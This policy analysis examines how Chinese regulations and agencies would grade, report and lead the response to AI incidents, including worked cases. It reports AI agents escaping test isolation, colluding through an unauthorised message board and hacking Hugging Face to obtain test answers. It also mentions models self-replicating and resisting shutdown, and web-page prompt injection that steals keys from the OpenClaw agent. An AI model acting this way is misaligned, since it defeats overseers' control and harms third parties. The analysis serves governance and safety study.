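Suppose a hospital's admissions desk and a travel company's booking assistant run on the same model, and the same technical fault makes both fail for a day. The hospital's incident would normally rank higher because its service is more important and patients may suffer. If the booking assistant instead spread a false report that caused panic across the country, the social harm could put the incident in the highest grade even if the travel company lost almost nothing.

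The four levels are 1 (especially major), 2 (major), 3 (significant) and 4 (general). Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of Level 2. By the same logic, a provider might put a long outage of a popular but inessential service at Level 3, and a brief fault that exposed a few users' conversations at Level 4.

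Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) presents the guidance mainly as a tool for controlling content, but acknowledges that it addresses other risks too. The guidance uses misinformation to illustrate its highest level, which supports this view. Still, much of the advice would be equally useful after a data leak or a cyberattack.

### What a provider does in each phase

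The steps below, arranged by the Response Guide's four phases, come from *AI Safety in China*'s account.

| Phase | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Write a response strategy, form an incident response team, decide how staff will escalate a problem, run training and drills, and keep its library of tests up to date |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, and the system's traffic, in real time, with automatic alerts |
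| Response | Classify the incident, activate the plan, contain the harm by suspending the service or retraining the model, and report to regulators |
| Review and improvement | Audit what happened, share the lessons, and update the strategy, manuals and training |

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. An attacker alters the reference documents the chatbot consults, and it begins to recommend dangerous doses. Monitoring the model's parameters would not reveal the attack, because the attacker hasn't changed them. An automatic check on the chatbot's answers might detect the sudden change in recommended doses and alert the response team.

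The team would then classify the event as a data security incident and grade it. The incident could be serious even if the company had lost little money, because people's health depends on the answers. The team would suspend the chatbot, restore the original documents and test the answers before reopening the service. The company would not need to retrain the model, but it would have to warn users who had already received bad advice. In the review, it could add questions about doses to its test library and restrict who can edit the documents.

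This sequence works best if the company has already decided who may suspend the service. If an engineer first needs permission from several executives, the chatbot will keep giving dangerous advice while the engineer waits. A drill before launch would quickly expose this problem.

#### Notice to regulators

The legal duty to notify regulators of significant incidents has to come from somewhere other than the Response Guide, although *AI Safety in China* describes the guide as requiring companies to do so. TC260 released the guide 11 days after the CAC issued the Reporting Measures. A provider would need the guide to organise its own response and the annex to the Reporting Measures to determine whether it must report.

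The two grades may differ. A company could treat the medicine chatbot's failure as very serious under the Response Guide because of the danger to patients, but find that the failure had caused too little measurable damage to meet any of the annex's numerical thresholds. The company would then have to consider the annex's catch-all criteria and any duties under other laws. A cautious company would probably report anyway, since regulators are unlikely to be sympathetic if patients die after it decided not to.

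### Where the advice falls short for frontier models

The Response Guide's containment methods depend on the provider still controlling its model. Suspending a public chatbot does not stop a copy of its model that is already running on someone else's servers. Retraining does not help if thieves have taken the weights, because they keep the old version. If a model has altered its own shutdown script, the provider may not be able to suspend it in the usual way.

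The Response Guide is written for service providers, which creates another gap. A frontier developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If an agent attacked an outside company during a test, a response team set up only for the public chatbot might not be monitoring the right system. The developer could extend the same procedures to its research computers, but the Response Guide does not focus on internal use.

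Chinese researchers were already studying these dangers when TC260 finished the text. *AI Safety in China* reports that between June and September 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published a study of whether AI agents would copy themselves without instructions. It tested situations such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in the agent's operating resources, and more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The tests were designed to provoke this behaviour, so they do not measure how often it would happen in normal use. But since this research was already under way, TC260 is unlikely to have left these dangers out through ignorance. It may have started with the incidents that providers face most often.

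Version 3.0 of the Governance Framework covers the frontier risks much better than the Response Guide does, but it is a broad framework and the Guide is a set of procedures. An engineer facing a model that will not shut down would find the problem recognized in the Framework, but would need the Guide to learn how to form a response team and escalate the matter. Neither document names anyone to command the response.

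### Why non-binding guidance may still matter

Guidance can influence how regulators apply the law. Wen compares version 3.0, which is not mandatory, to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. The Response Guide could work in the same way, because the Cybersecurity Law requires an emergency plan but does not describe in any detail what a good one for an AI service would include. If an AI provider had no response team, held no drills and could not suspend its own chatbot, the CAC could point to the Response Guide as evidence that its plan was inadequate. A provider that had followed the guide would also have a better case for leniency under the Reporting Measures.

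TC260's guidance also sometimes becomes a formal standard. The best example is GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on generative AI security. According to a translator's note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the standard's drafters based it on a technical document that TC260 had published in February 2024. A draft of the standard followed in May, and the authorities issued the final version on 25 April 2025.

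The Response Guide may not follow the same path as the February 2024 document, which was immediately useful to companies seeking permission to launch a product. Emergency procedures bring few visible benefits until something goes wrong. CSET also questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese AI companies compete intensely and release new models quickly. The same pressures could lead a company to write a good emergency plan but never practise it.

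Even without a formal standard, following the guidance could leave companies better prepared. The newsletter argues that classifying incidents and practising procedures will build capacity that China could later apply to frontier risks. This seems right for basic skills such as preserving logs, reaching the right executive at night and contacting regulators quickly, all of which a team would need if a model escaped control. Contacts between organisations may help too. The drafters of TC260's January 2026 guide to using AI safely included CNCERT, the Ministry of Emergency Management's big data centre, major banks, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, so some of the people who would have to cooperate in a crisis have already worked together.

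A company that has only rehearsed responses to data leaks and illegal content will not necessarily know how to investigate a model that deceives its testers. Making the current Response Guide a national standard would not solve this, because the standard would have the same gaps. TC260 would first need to add procedures for stolen weights, agents that attack other systems, and models that resist shutdown, including a drill in which the normal off switch fails.

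## Which agency would be in charge

No published Chinese text puts one agency in charge of AI emergencies. The CAC is the most likely lead for an AI incident that damages networks or data. It is much less likely to lead when the harm is a bombing, an explosion or an epidemic, because other departments already lead the response to those.

"Lead" here means the central department that would direct or coordinate the national response. A provincial government would normally command the response on site, and in the most serious cases China's leadership could set up a special headquarters with authority over every department.

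### The case for the CAC

The argument for the CAC has five premises:

1. The CAC receives reports of serious cybersecurity incidents.
2. Its Party office coordinates the response to cybersecurity emergencies.
3. It regulates AI services that are open to the public.
4. It guides the AI Safety Governance Framework.
5. A frontier AI incident is a cybersecurity incident.

The premises about the CAC's existing roles are all broadly true, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. The argument is weakest where it assumes that a frontier AI incident is a cybersecurity incident.

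In China Law Library's translation of the Reporting Measures, the CAC coordinates the "administration of cybersecurity incident reports", which does not include running the response. Reports about critical infrastructure go first to the industry regulator and the police. Still, an agency that receives a company's report early has an advantage, because it can call the others together while they are still finding out what happened.

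The best evidence that the CAC would be in charge is the role of the Party office. The office drew up and issued the 2017 cybersecurity plan, China Daily reported, under its earlier name, the Office of the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs. The 2025 overall plan then confirmed it as coordinator for cybersecurity, network data and information security emergencies. Under section 2.1 of Xinhua's text of the overall plan, central departments also handle general coordination for national command bodies in their fields. So if the leadership set up a headquarters for a cyber emergency, the CAC would probably run its office, even if a more senior official led the headquarters. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that the Party office serves, which gives ministries a good reason to cooperate.

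But the CAC can coordinate other agencies without being their superior. Article 8 of the Cybersecurity Law, in its original 2016 version, makes the CAC responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work but leaves the telecoms and police authorities responsible within their own remits.

The CAC's power over public AI services gives it useful information about them. Zhang and colleagues explain that the 2023 Interim Measures require providers to register their models if their services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC would therefore have records on most widely used chatbots and know whom to call at the company. It would know much less about a model that a developer had kept for internal use. Running an emergency is also a different job from approving a product. If a bomber had used a chatbot, the CAC could make the provider hand over information and fix the model, but nobody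 would expect it to lead the search for the bomber.

The Governance Framework is the least informative about which agency would be in charge. Sheehan and Singer note that the two bodies behind version 2.0, TC260 and CNCERT, both sit under the CAC, so the CAC has a strong claim to expertise in AI risk. However, the Framework's risk grading is meant for each industry's regulators to adopt and adapt to their own fields. This suggests shared responsibility more than a single AI authority.

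### Whether an AI incident is a cyber incident

The definition of a cybersecurity incident clearly covers a hacking campaign run by an AI model, but probably not a poisoning planned with advice from a chatbot that was otherwise working normally. The premise therefore fails for some frontier AI incidents, including some of those that could kill the most people.

Two weaker arguments could still support the CAC's claim. First, the overall plan also assigns the CAC "information security" emergencies. The published text does not define that term, and it could be read to cover dangerous output from a model. Second, many AI incidents will look like cyber incidents at first. Engineers reading logs will often be the ones who notice them, and the reports their companies must make end up with the CAC.

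Both arguments have some force. The wording on information security could well make the CAC responsible for having dangerous instructions removed from the internet, though hardly for treating people who had already been poisoned. The argument about first appearances works for an agent that breaks into servers, but not for an engineered pathogen, which doctors would probably notice long before anyone connected it with a chatbot.

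The texts leave room for interpretation, so a lot depends on how officials think about AI. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan described conflicting accounts of their thinking. Parts of the Chinese bureaucracy seemed to regard Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic with unusually strong hacking abilities, as "just a new cyber thing" of the kind they had always dealt with. Other officials appeared shaken and wanted to talk about it. These accounts are second-hand, and Sheehan added that outsiders did not yet know what the Party leadership had concluded.

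If the relaxed view prevails, officials would probably pass most AI incidents to the CAC out of habit, including some that don't fit its responsibilities well. Officials who see frontier AI as something new would be quicker to ask the leadership for a special command.

### The rival claims

#### MIIT

MIIT's claim to lead is strongest when an incident stays within the telecoms and internet industries, where it already regulates the companies and has its own 2017 plan and response office. But that plan implements the CAC's national plan, as CMS points out. If banks and hospitals are failing too, MIIT has no good argument for staying in charge.

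If a model were stolen, MIIT could separately claim to be in charge of the response. Under MIIT's data security plan, the ministry's leading group for cybersecurity has unified leadership of the response to data security incidents in industry and information technology. One of the plan's principles is that whoever manages a line of business also manages the security of its data. An AI developer is a software company and its model weights are data, so the theft of the weights fits the plan quite well. However, the leading group works under the national data security coordination mechanism, which could assign the case to another body.

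The ministry also has people who understand models, and a commander dealing with a rogue model would want help from them. Zhang and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, evaluated fifteen code-generating models made by Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen family) and judged two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often the models helped people without expertise produce complete attack code.

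However, MIIT is not among the five departments that the overall plan puts in charge of coordinating a type of emergency, so it is more likely to be the CAC's main technical partner than to replace the CAC.

#### The police

The Ministry of Public Security would become involved if an incident included a suspected crime or a threat to public order. Under the overall plan, the ministry coordinates the response to major social security emergencies, including terrorism. If a group used an AI model to plan a bombing, the police would lead the response, and other agencies would be unlikely to object.

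Authority over hacking is more contested, because the police regulate network security as well as investigating crime. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities* (2020) describes a "core tension" dating from when the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. By then the police had run the Multi-Level Protection System for a decade. It ranks networks by how sensitive they are and how much a break-in would harm national security, and requires stronger protection for the higher ranks. The police could reasonably consider an AI-run attack on a highly ranked network their responsibility.

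The police would probably look for the attacker while the CAC coordinated the repairs. This could still cause friction if, for example, investigators want to leave a hacked server untouched but a hospital needs it working again within the hour.

The police have a weaker claim to lead the response when a model acts without anyone directing it. They could investigate engineers for negligence, or find that somebody released the model on purpose, but stopping the model would be mainly a technical job.

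#### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security would have a claim to be in charge if a foreign intelligence service were involved, most obviously if foreign spies stole a frontier model's weights. Its claim would rest on the Counter-Espionage Law, which makes the state security authorities responsible for counter-espionage. No published emergency plan gives the ministry a similar role, and the overall plan puts "foreign-related" emergencies in the social security category, where the police coordinate the major ones.

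A theft of this kind could also trigger the CAC's own plan. The highest grade in the 2017 plan covers the loss of sensitive state information that could affect social stability, according to Digital Watch's *China introduces emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents*. The theft of a model trained on government data might qualify. The CAC could then lead the visible response, such as telling other developers to check their systems, while state security officers investigated in secret. Outsiders might never learn which agency had final authority.

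#### Emergency management and the environment

The Ministry of Emergency Management would respond to an explosion, a fire or a collapsed building, whatever the cause. Under the overall plan, it organises, guides and coordinates the response to work-safety accidents and natural disasters. On paper, this role is broader than that of the CAC, which only "coordinates" the response to cyber emergencies. The ministry can also send its own responders, the national fire and rescue service, which the plan calls the permanent backbone of emergency rescue.

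If a chemical leak followed, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment would coordinate the pollution response. Neither ministry is well placed to decide whether an AI control system is safe to restart, so both would depend on the developer and on specialists from the CAC or MIIT. The ministries could still keep the lead while people were in danger.

#### The health authorities

The overall plan makes the National Health Commission responsible for health emergency work, which is triggered by an infectious outbreak, a cluster of unexplained illness or a mass poisoning. AI involvement makes little difference at the start, since patients need the same treatment whether or not a chatbot helped to create the pathogen.

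Evidence of a deliberate release would complicate this, because the event would then be both a public health emergency and a social security emergency. For such a case, the plan puts neither the health commission nor the police above the other. A higher command would almost certainly take charge of the response to a large biological attack.

Health officials have probably not prepared for AI's part in such an attack. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people in China have been more sceptical than Americans that AI would help terrorists build biological weapons, and tentatively suggested that this is because China worries less about foreign terrorist groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed and attributed the difference to assumptions about what AI can do. Both agreed that Chinese concern has been relatively low. If they are right, officials might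 learn of the link to a chatbot late, through the police investigation.

#### A command above the ministries

Under sections 2.1 and 3.3.3 of the overall plan, the Party leadership and the State Council can set up a national command for the most serious emergencies when they judge it necessary. The plan gives no more specific criteria. An AI incident that involved several departments' fields would be a good reason to form one, though neither section mentions that situation. A national command could settle the agencies' competing claims to be in charge, because it can give orders to the CAC, the police and the health commission.

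The published plan does not identify who would head the command for an AI emergency. If the emergency remained mainly digital, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), would be a natural base. If spies or stolen data were the main problem, the leadership might prefer to work through the Party's national security bodies. A disaster with many deaths would probably call for a senior State Council leader who could direct hospitals, transport and rescue teams. These are inferences from how the plan divides the work, since China has not yet had to form such a command.

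### OpenClaw, February and March 2026

The best evidence of how the agencies behave in practice comes from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread across China in early 2026. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created it and introduced it in November 2025. Users give it instructions in ordinary language, and it operates their computer by reading files, opening the browser and running programs. Chinese users nicknamed it the lobster, after its logo.

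By early February, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in one week, according to Steinberger's figures in StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers to run it on.

MIIT reacted first, warning on 5 February that some users were running OpenClaw with poor security settings, which left them open to cyberattacks and data leaks. It told organisations to check which of their systems were reachable from the public internet and to control who could log in. StratNews Global notes that the warning was not a ban.

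OpenClaw kept spreading, partly with government money. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that a high-tech zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers for OpenClaw projects, and a district of Shenzhen offered up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects. Wuxi and Changshu also announced support.

On the evening of 10 March, CNCERT issued a risk alert. China Daily (2026) reported that CNCERT called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that an attacker who got in could easily take over the whole system. Attackers could also hide instructions in a web page to trick the agent into revealing a user's system keys. Liao and Chen report two more risks from the alert: plugins that steal passwords, and an agent that misunderstands its user and deletes important emails.

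MIIT's vulnerability database followed on 11 March with its own list of "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes advice for offices, IT departments, personal assistants and financial trading. The advice was to install official updates, keep OpenClaw off the public internet where possible and give it no more permissions than it needed. On the same day, the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, announced free computing credits for people who wanted to use OpenClaw.

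Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the preceding days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that the devices could be checked and the software possibly removed. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reported that the central bank also warned about AI in finance.

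Two more ministries then became involved. On 13 March an information security centre under the Ministry of Public Security reported that about 23,000 OpenClaw installations in China were reachable from the internet, out of more than 200,000 worldwide (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). The centre also warned that agents might ignore their users' instructions, take unauthorised actions or take control of a device. On 17 March the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual for users (MLex, 2026, *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*).

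Finally, on 22 March, CNCERT and an industry body, the Cyberspace Security Association of China, released joint guidelines. They covered individual users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, including the companies that were making OpenClaw easy to install. According to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), individuals should run the agent only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, and cloud providers should assess its security and strengthen the protection of their servers.

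#### Coordination without a visible coordinator

Over a little more than six weeks, MIIT, CNCERT, the central bank, the police and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings or advice, much of it similar, but no agency publicly took charge. The warnings of 10 and 11 March came from the technical arms of two regulators, the CAC and MIIT.

A company that wanted to follow official advice had to read several documents, and no agency had said publicly which one came first if they differed. The division of labour may still have been sensible, since the central bank dealt with finance, MIIT's database gave advice for particular uses, and the joint guidelines gathered advice for everyone. The timing in the second week of March also suggests that the agencies were talking to each other.

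Central and local governments took conflicting approaches to OpenClaw. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes the warnings as an attempt to cool enthusiasm that had reached local governments as well as companies. Meanwhile, Hefei and Shenzhen were paying people to build on the software. An agency with clear responsibility for the problem could have asked the cities to attach security conditions to their subsidies, but there is no public sign that any agency did.

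The episode mildly supports the CAC's claim. CNCERT produced the broadest guidance and was the only agency in the episode to publish with an industry body. But MIIT had warned the public more than a month before CNCERT's March alert, and Bloomberg Law does not name the issuer of the notices that imposed restrictions in state bodies. Those restrictions also needed no emergency powers, since government can decide what runs on its own office computers.

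OpenClaw is a poor guide to how China would handle a real disaster, though. Its dangers were mostly potential, and the only harm Liao and Chen describe in any detail is a series of fraudulent charges on one person's credit card. The authorities had weeks to respond, and did not publicly declare an emergency or set up a headquarters. Five agencies can publish advice at the same time, but a choice such as whether to disconnect a data centre requires a single decision, which would put far more pressure on the leadership to name a commander. The lack of one in March 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that there would be none in a crisis.

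### CNCERT's testing initiative

On 18 May 2026 CNCERT announced an initiative to test the cybersecurity of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) says that several government agencies, including the CAC and at least one ministry, guided the initiative. The tracker lists it as under deliberation, so it was not yet a settled requirement for developers.

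This arrangement, in which one technical body does the work and several agencies jointly guide it, is closer to what a serious incident would need than the parallel warnings about OpenClaw were. If the testing goes ahead, CNCERT's staff would get to know the main models before an emergency, and the agencies would get used to working from the same results. That would be valuable in China, where Sheehan thinks developers test for frontier risks much less thoroughly than American developers do, partly because they already have so much regulatory compliance work.

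Shared guidance could become a problem if a test found something alarming, because the announcement of the testing initiative does not settle who would decide whether to delay a model's release, warn its users or start an emergency response. The initiative also concerns cybersecurity, so placing AI testing with the national computer emergency team strengthens the CAC's position on hacking and software flaws but does little to establish who would be responsible for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

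### Why the China AI Safety and Development Association would not take charge

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, but it is not an emergency authority. Its English name also makes it seem more established than it is; the Chinese name translates more literally as a research network on AI development and safety.

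The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris, as a coalition of existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. It mainly represents China in discussions abroad, and it also advises the government. Unlike the British and American AI safety institutes, it does not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

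CnAISDA therefore lacks what an emergency authority needs. No reports go to it under the Reporting Measures, the overall plan does not mention it, and no published text lets it give orders to a company. Its most practical domestic role so far has been bringing companies together. In July 2025 it convened a session at the World AI Conference where developers updated their voluntary safety commitments, and Zhang and colleagues count five companies that signed for the first time. The updated commitments include assessing the risk of misuse in frontier fields, but they give the association no power over a company that breaks them.

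Its members could still be very useful in a crisis. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have all evaluated AI models, in some cases for catastrophic risks such as helping users make dangerous chemicals. Its experts include Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The overall plan allows command bodies to recruit expert groups, and these are the kind of people they would recruit. They would advise as individuals or through their own institutions.

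CnAISDA might also be the first to hear if a foreign safety institute discovered that a Chinese model was behaving dangerously, because the institute might contact the Chinese organisation it already knew. CnAISDA would then have to find the right government agency, which could take too long in an AI incident.

Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA could eventually prompt China to build more capacity inside government for monitoring catastrophic risks. CnAISDA in its present form does not have a serious claim to lead, but a government body with its own testers and legal powers would.

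### The likely lead for each type of harm

The judgements below are based on the published texts and the limited evidence from practice. "High" confidence means at least an 80% chance that the named body would lead, and "moderate" means a better than even chance. "Low" means the body is the most likely of several candidates but could easily be the wrong one. An unpublished plan could overturn any of these judgements.

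| Main harm | Likely lead | Confidence | What could change the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, outages or data loss across several industries | CAC | High | Deaths, or damage severe enough for a national command |
| An incident confined to telecoms and internet companies | MIIT | Moderate | Spread to banks, hospitals or other industries |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | CAC | Low | Foreign spies, ordinary criminals, or a decision to use MIIT's data plan |
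| A terrorist attack planned with a model's help | Ministry of Public Security | High | Casualties on a national scale |
| An industrial explosion caused by an AI control system | Ministry of Emergency Management | High | Evidence of sabotage |
| An outbreak from an engineered pathogen | National Health Commission | Moderate | Proof of a deliberate release, or rapid spread between provinces |
| Dangerous answers from a public chatbot, with no harm yet | CAC | Moderate | Evidence that a user is planning an attack |
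| A model spreading between networks outside human control | National command, with the CAC running its office | Moderate | A small or slow incident, which the CAC might handle alone |
| Dangerous behaviour inside a developer's laboratory | CAC | Low | Almost any decision by a senior official |

The lead agency is easiest to predict when the type of physical harm is familiar. China has dealt with explosions and terrorist attacks before, and officials don't have much reason to change who leads because AI was the cause. In these cases the CAC would probably investigate the model's role and deal with its developer.

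If a model's weights were stolen, it would be hard to predict which agency would lead, because that depends heavily on who stole them, and investigators might not know for months. The Cyberspace Administration of China is slightly more likely to lead than other agencies, but only because the developer would probably report the theft to it as a cybersecurity incident. If investigators suspected a foreign government, the Ministry of State Security could take over the most important decisions within a day, with or without an announcement.

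If a model were spreading by itself, some decisions would be too large for the CAC to make alone. Officials would have to choose between shutting down data centres that hospitals rely on and letting the model keep copying itself, and they might have to ask foreign governments to switch off servers too. China's leaders would probably want to make those decisions themselves. But until they learned that the incident was more than an ordinary network attack, the CAC would most likely be handling it as one.

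## Four frontier AI cases worked through the rules

The four cases below involve an imaginary private AI developer in Hangzhou. The cybersecurity rules cover the theft of its model and a break-in by its AI agents fairly well, although the grade of each incident is debatable. The rules barely apply to a pathogen made with a downloaded model or to an alarming test result.

The cases share these assumptions:

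- The developer runs a public chatbot in China and also trains models that it keeps to itself.
- Officials have not designated any of the systems involved as critical information infrastructure.
- The developer does no classified or military work.
- The time limit for a report runs from when the company learns of the incident.
- Everyone reports at the last permitted moment, though a sensible company would be quicker.
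- No unpublished emergency plan changes the result.

### Case 1: an intruder steals an unreleased model

On Saturday night an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password and copies the weights of a developer's unreleased model. The intruder deletes nothing, interrupts no service and takes no personal information. A security engineer notices the transfer at 09:00 on Monday. The developer spent 300 million yuan training the model, and no authority has classified the weights as "important data".

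The theft is a cybersecurity incident, because a network attack has harmed data and the loss of a frontier model plausibly affects the economy or national security. The grade is much less certain, because it depends on what counts as "direct economic loss". The cost of investigating the theft and rebuilding the servers, say 3 million yuan, is below the reporting threshold, while the full cost of training is far above the threshold for the highest grade. The narrower count seems closer to the term's meaning, since the developer still has the model and has mainly lost future sales.

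National security is a better reason to report. If the model is good at hacking, its theft poses at least a relatively serious threat, whatever it cost to train. The incident would then be relatively major under the annex's catch-all clause, or major if the developer's tests had shown that the model was very dangerous.

Grading would be easier if officials had already classified the weights. Mayer Brown writes that a theft of important data is automatically at least "relatively major", and that a theft of "core data", a more sensitive category, is at least "major". "Automatically" may be too strong, because under the 2023 draft of the annex, a theft of important data reached the highest grade only if it also posed an especially serious threat to national security and social stability. But if officials had classified a frontier model as important data, its developer could hardly argue that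 its theft posed no serious threat.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The developer discovers the theft, starts grading it and calls the police |
| By 13:00 | The developer sends its first report to the Zhejiang CAC |
| By 14:00 | The Zhejiang CAC tells the national CAC, if the incident is major or worse |
| Later on Monday | The developer informs its industry regulator, with no fixed hour |
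| Tuesday 09:00 | The 24-hour limit for reporting a suspected crime expires |

The Reporting Measures require operators to report possible crimes "immediately" (China Law Library's translation), so the developer should not wait for the 24-hour limit in Han Kun's guide. The Measures also require reports to meet any rules set by the industry's regulator. If officials had designated the training servers as critical information infrastructure, the developer would have had to report to the infrastructure's protection department and the police by 10:00.

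Officials could use either the 2017 cybersecurity plan or MIIT's data security plan. MIIT's plan grades an incident by its effects on national security, company networks, production and the economy. Since the theft left the networks and production running, this grade would also depend mainly on national security. The CAC is slightly more likely than any other agency to lead the response, unless the thief worked for a foreign government.

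The rules do least to establish how dangerous the stolen model is. The first report, or a later supplement, must describe possible further harm, so the developer should explain what the model can do. But the Reporting Measures do not require the developer to have tested the model for dangerous abilities, and the CAC would probably have no registration file on an unreleased model. Officials might have to decide how hard to search for the thief without knowing whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

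### Case 2: agents under test break into another company

#### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

This case resembles a real one. In July 2026 the American developer OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safety limits switched off and the test environment cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The Ministry of State Security's *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated operations, including the theft of login credentials, without any human instruction. Hu and Qin's *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (2026) summarises an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

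OpenAI took more than a week to realise what had happened, according to a Reuters investigation retold in the *Global Times*' *史无前例！美国出现人工智能失控事故，更多内幕曝光* (2026). The agents began trying to escape around 9 July, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's staff found traces of the escape in their logs on 18 and 19 July, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

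#### The Chinese reaction

State media initially presented the incident as an American failure and a Chinese success. When Hugging Face asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish the victim from the attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The *Global Times* announced in its headline that China had come to the rescue (*前所未有的人工智能失控事故！中方救场*, 2026). *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who argued that strict filters can leave defenders without help. This is a fair point, but it has little to do with whether a Chinese developer could control its own agents.

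The Ministry of State Security's notice of 5 August was the most direct official response. The ministry said that an out-of-control model might give no warning, be impossible to stop and leave no clear trail for investigators. However, its advice was for the public and government staff, whom it told to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, limit the permissions they give to AI, and keep secrets off the internet. ITHome's *OpenAI相关AI智能体被曝“越界”* (2026) reports that the ministry publicised another case in September, in which agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and used it to exchange messages.

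Officials differed in tone. On 14 September, TC260 published its account of models that escape tests and attack real systems. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that spreading "threat narratives" about AI served nobody's interests, according to Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). The spokesperson was answering a question about calls from American technology executives to slow frontier development, not about the July incident.

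By the autumn, Chinese experts were paying more attention to regulation and to their own test results. In a state television report that Shangyou News carried as *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？*, the AI researcher Zeng Yi said that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that neutral third parties should check their work. In October, Hu Naying of CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that CAICT had reproduced the problem in tests, where some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu added that such incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control, and called for better incident reporting. None of these statements addressed whether Chinese developers would have to report a similar break-in.

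#### The same event in China

Suppose the Hangzhou developer is testing its agents' hacking skills. Over the weekend, several agents escape through an unknown software flaw and break into a training company in Shenzhen that wrote some of the test questions. They copy the answers but no personal information. The training company discovers the break-in at 09:00 on Monday but doesn't know who was responsible. It expects to lose 1 million yuan. The developer finds the agents' traces in its own logs at 17:00.

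This is clearly a cybersecurity incident, since the agents harmed a network and its data. It would also be one if the developer's staff had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, as Hu and Qin note happened in some of the American cases. That mistake would be a human factor, but it would make leniency harder to get.

The incident reaches none of the numerical thresholds, so it is reportable only if it poses a serious enough threat. The training company sees a small break-in and could reasonably grade it as "ordinary". The developer knows that its agents attacked a third party without instructions and might do so again, which makes "relatively major" the better grade.

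| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The training company discovers the break-in and calls the police |
| By 13:00 | The training company reports to the Guangdong CAC, but only if it grades the incident as relatively major or worse |
| 17:00 | The developer finds the traces, stops the tests and calls the police |
| By 21:00 | The developer sends its first report to the Zhejiang CAC |
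| By 22:00 | The Zhejiang CAC tells the national CAC, if it considers the incident major or worse |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The developer is still investigating, and must send any missing details promptly (by Tuesday evening, on the strictest translation of the rule) |

In China Law Library's translation, an operator must grade "any" incident it becomes aware of, and the text doesn't limit this to incidents on its own network. The agents also broke through the developer's own security, so the developer should report even if, as it might argue, only the victim has to.

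The four-hour time limit does not start until somebody checks the logs, so a Chinese developer that followed OpenAI's timetable could have reported on 18 July, a week after the break-in began, and still met the deadline. The Reporting Measures also do not require the developer to notify the company attacked by its agents. That company might spend days looking for a human hacker unless the developer, the police or the CAC told it that AI agents were responsible.

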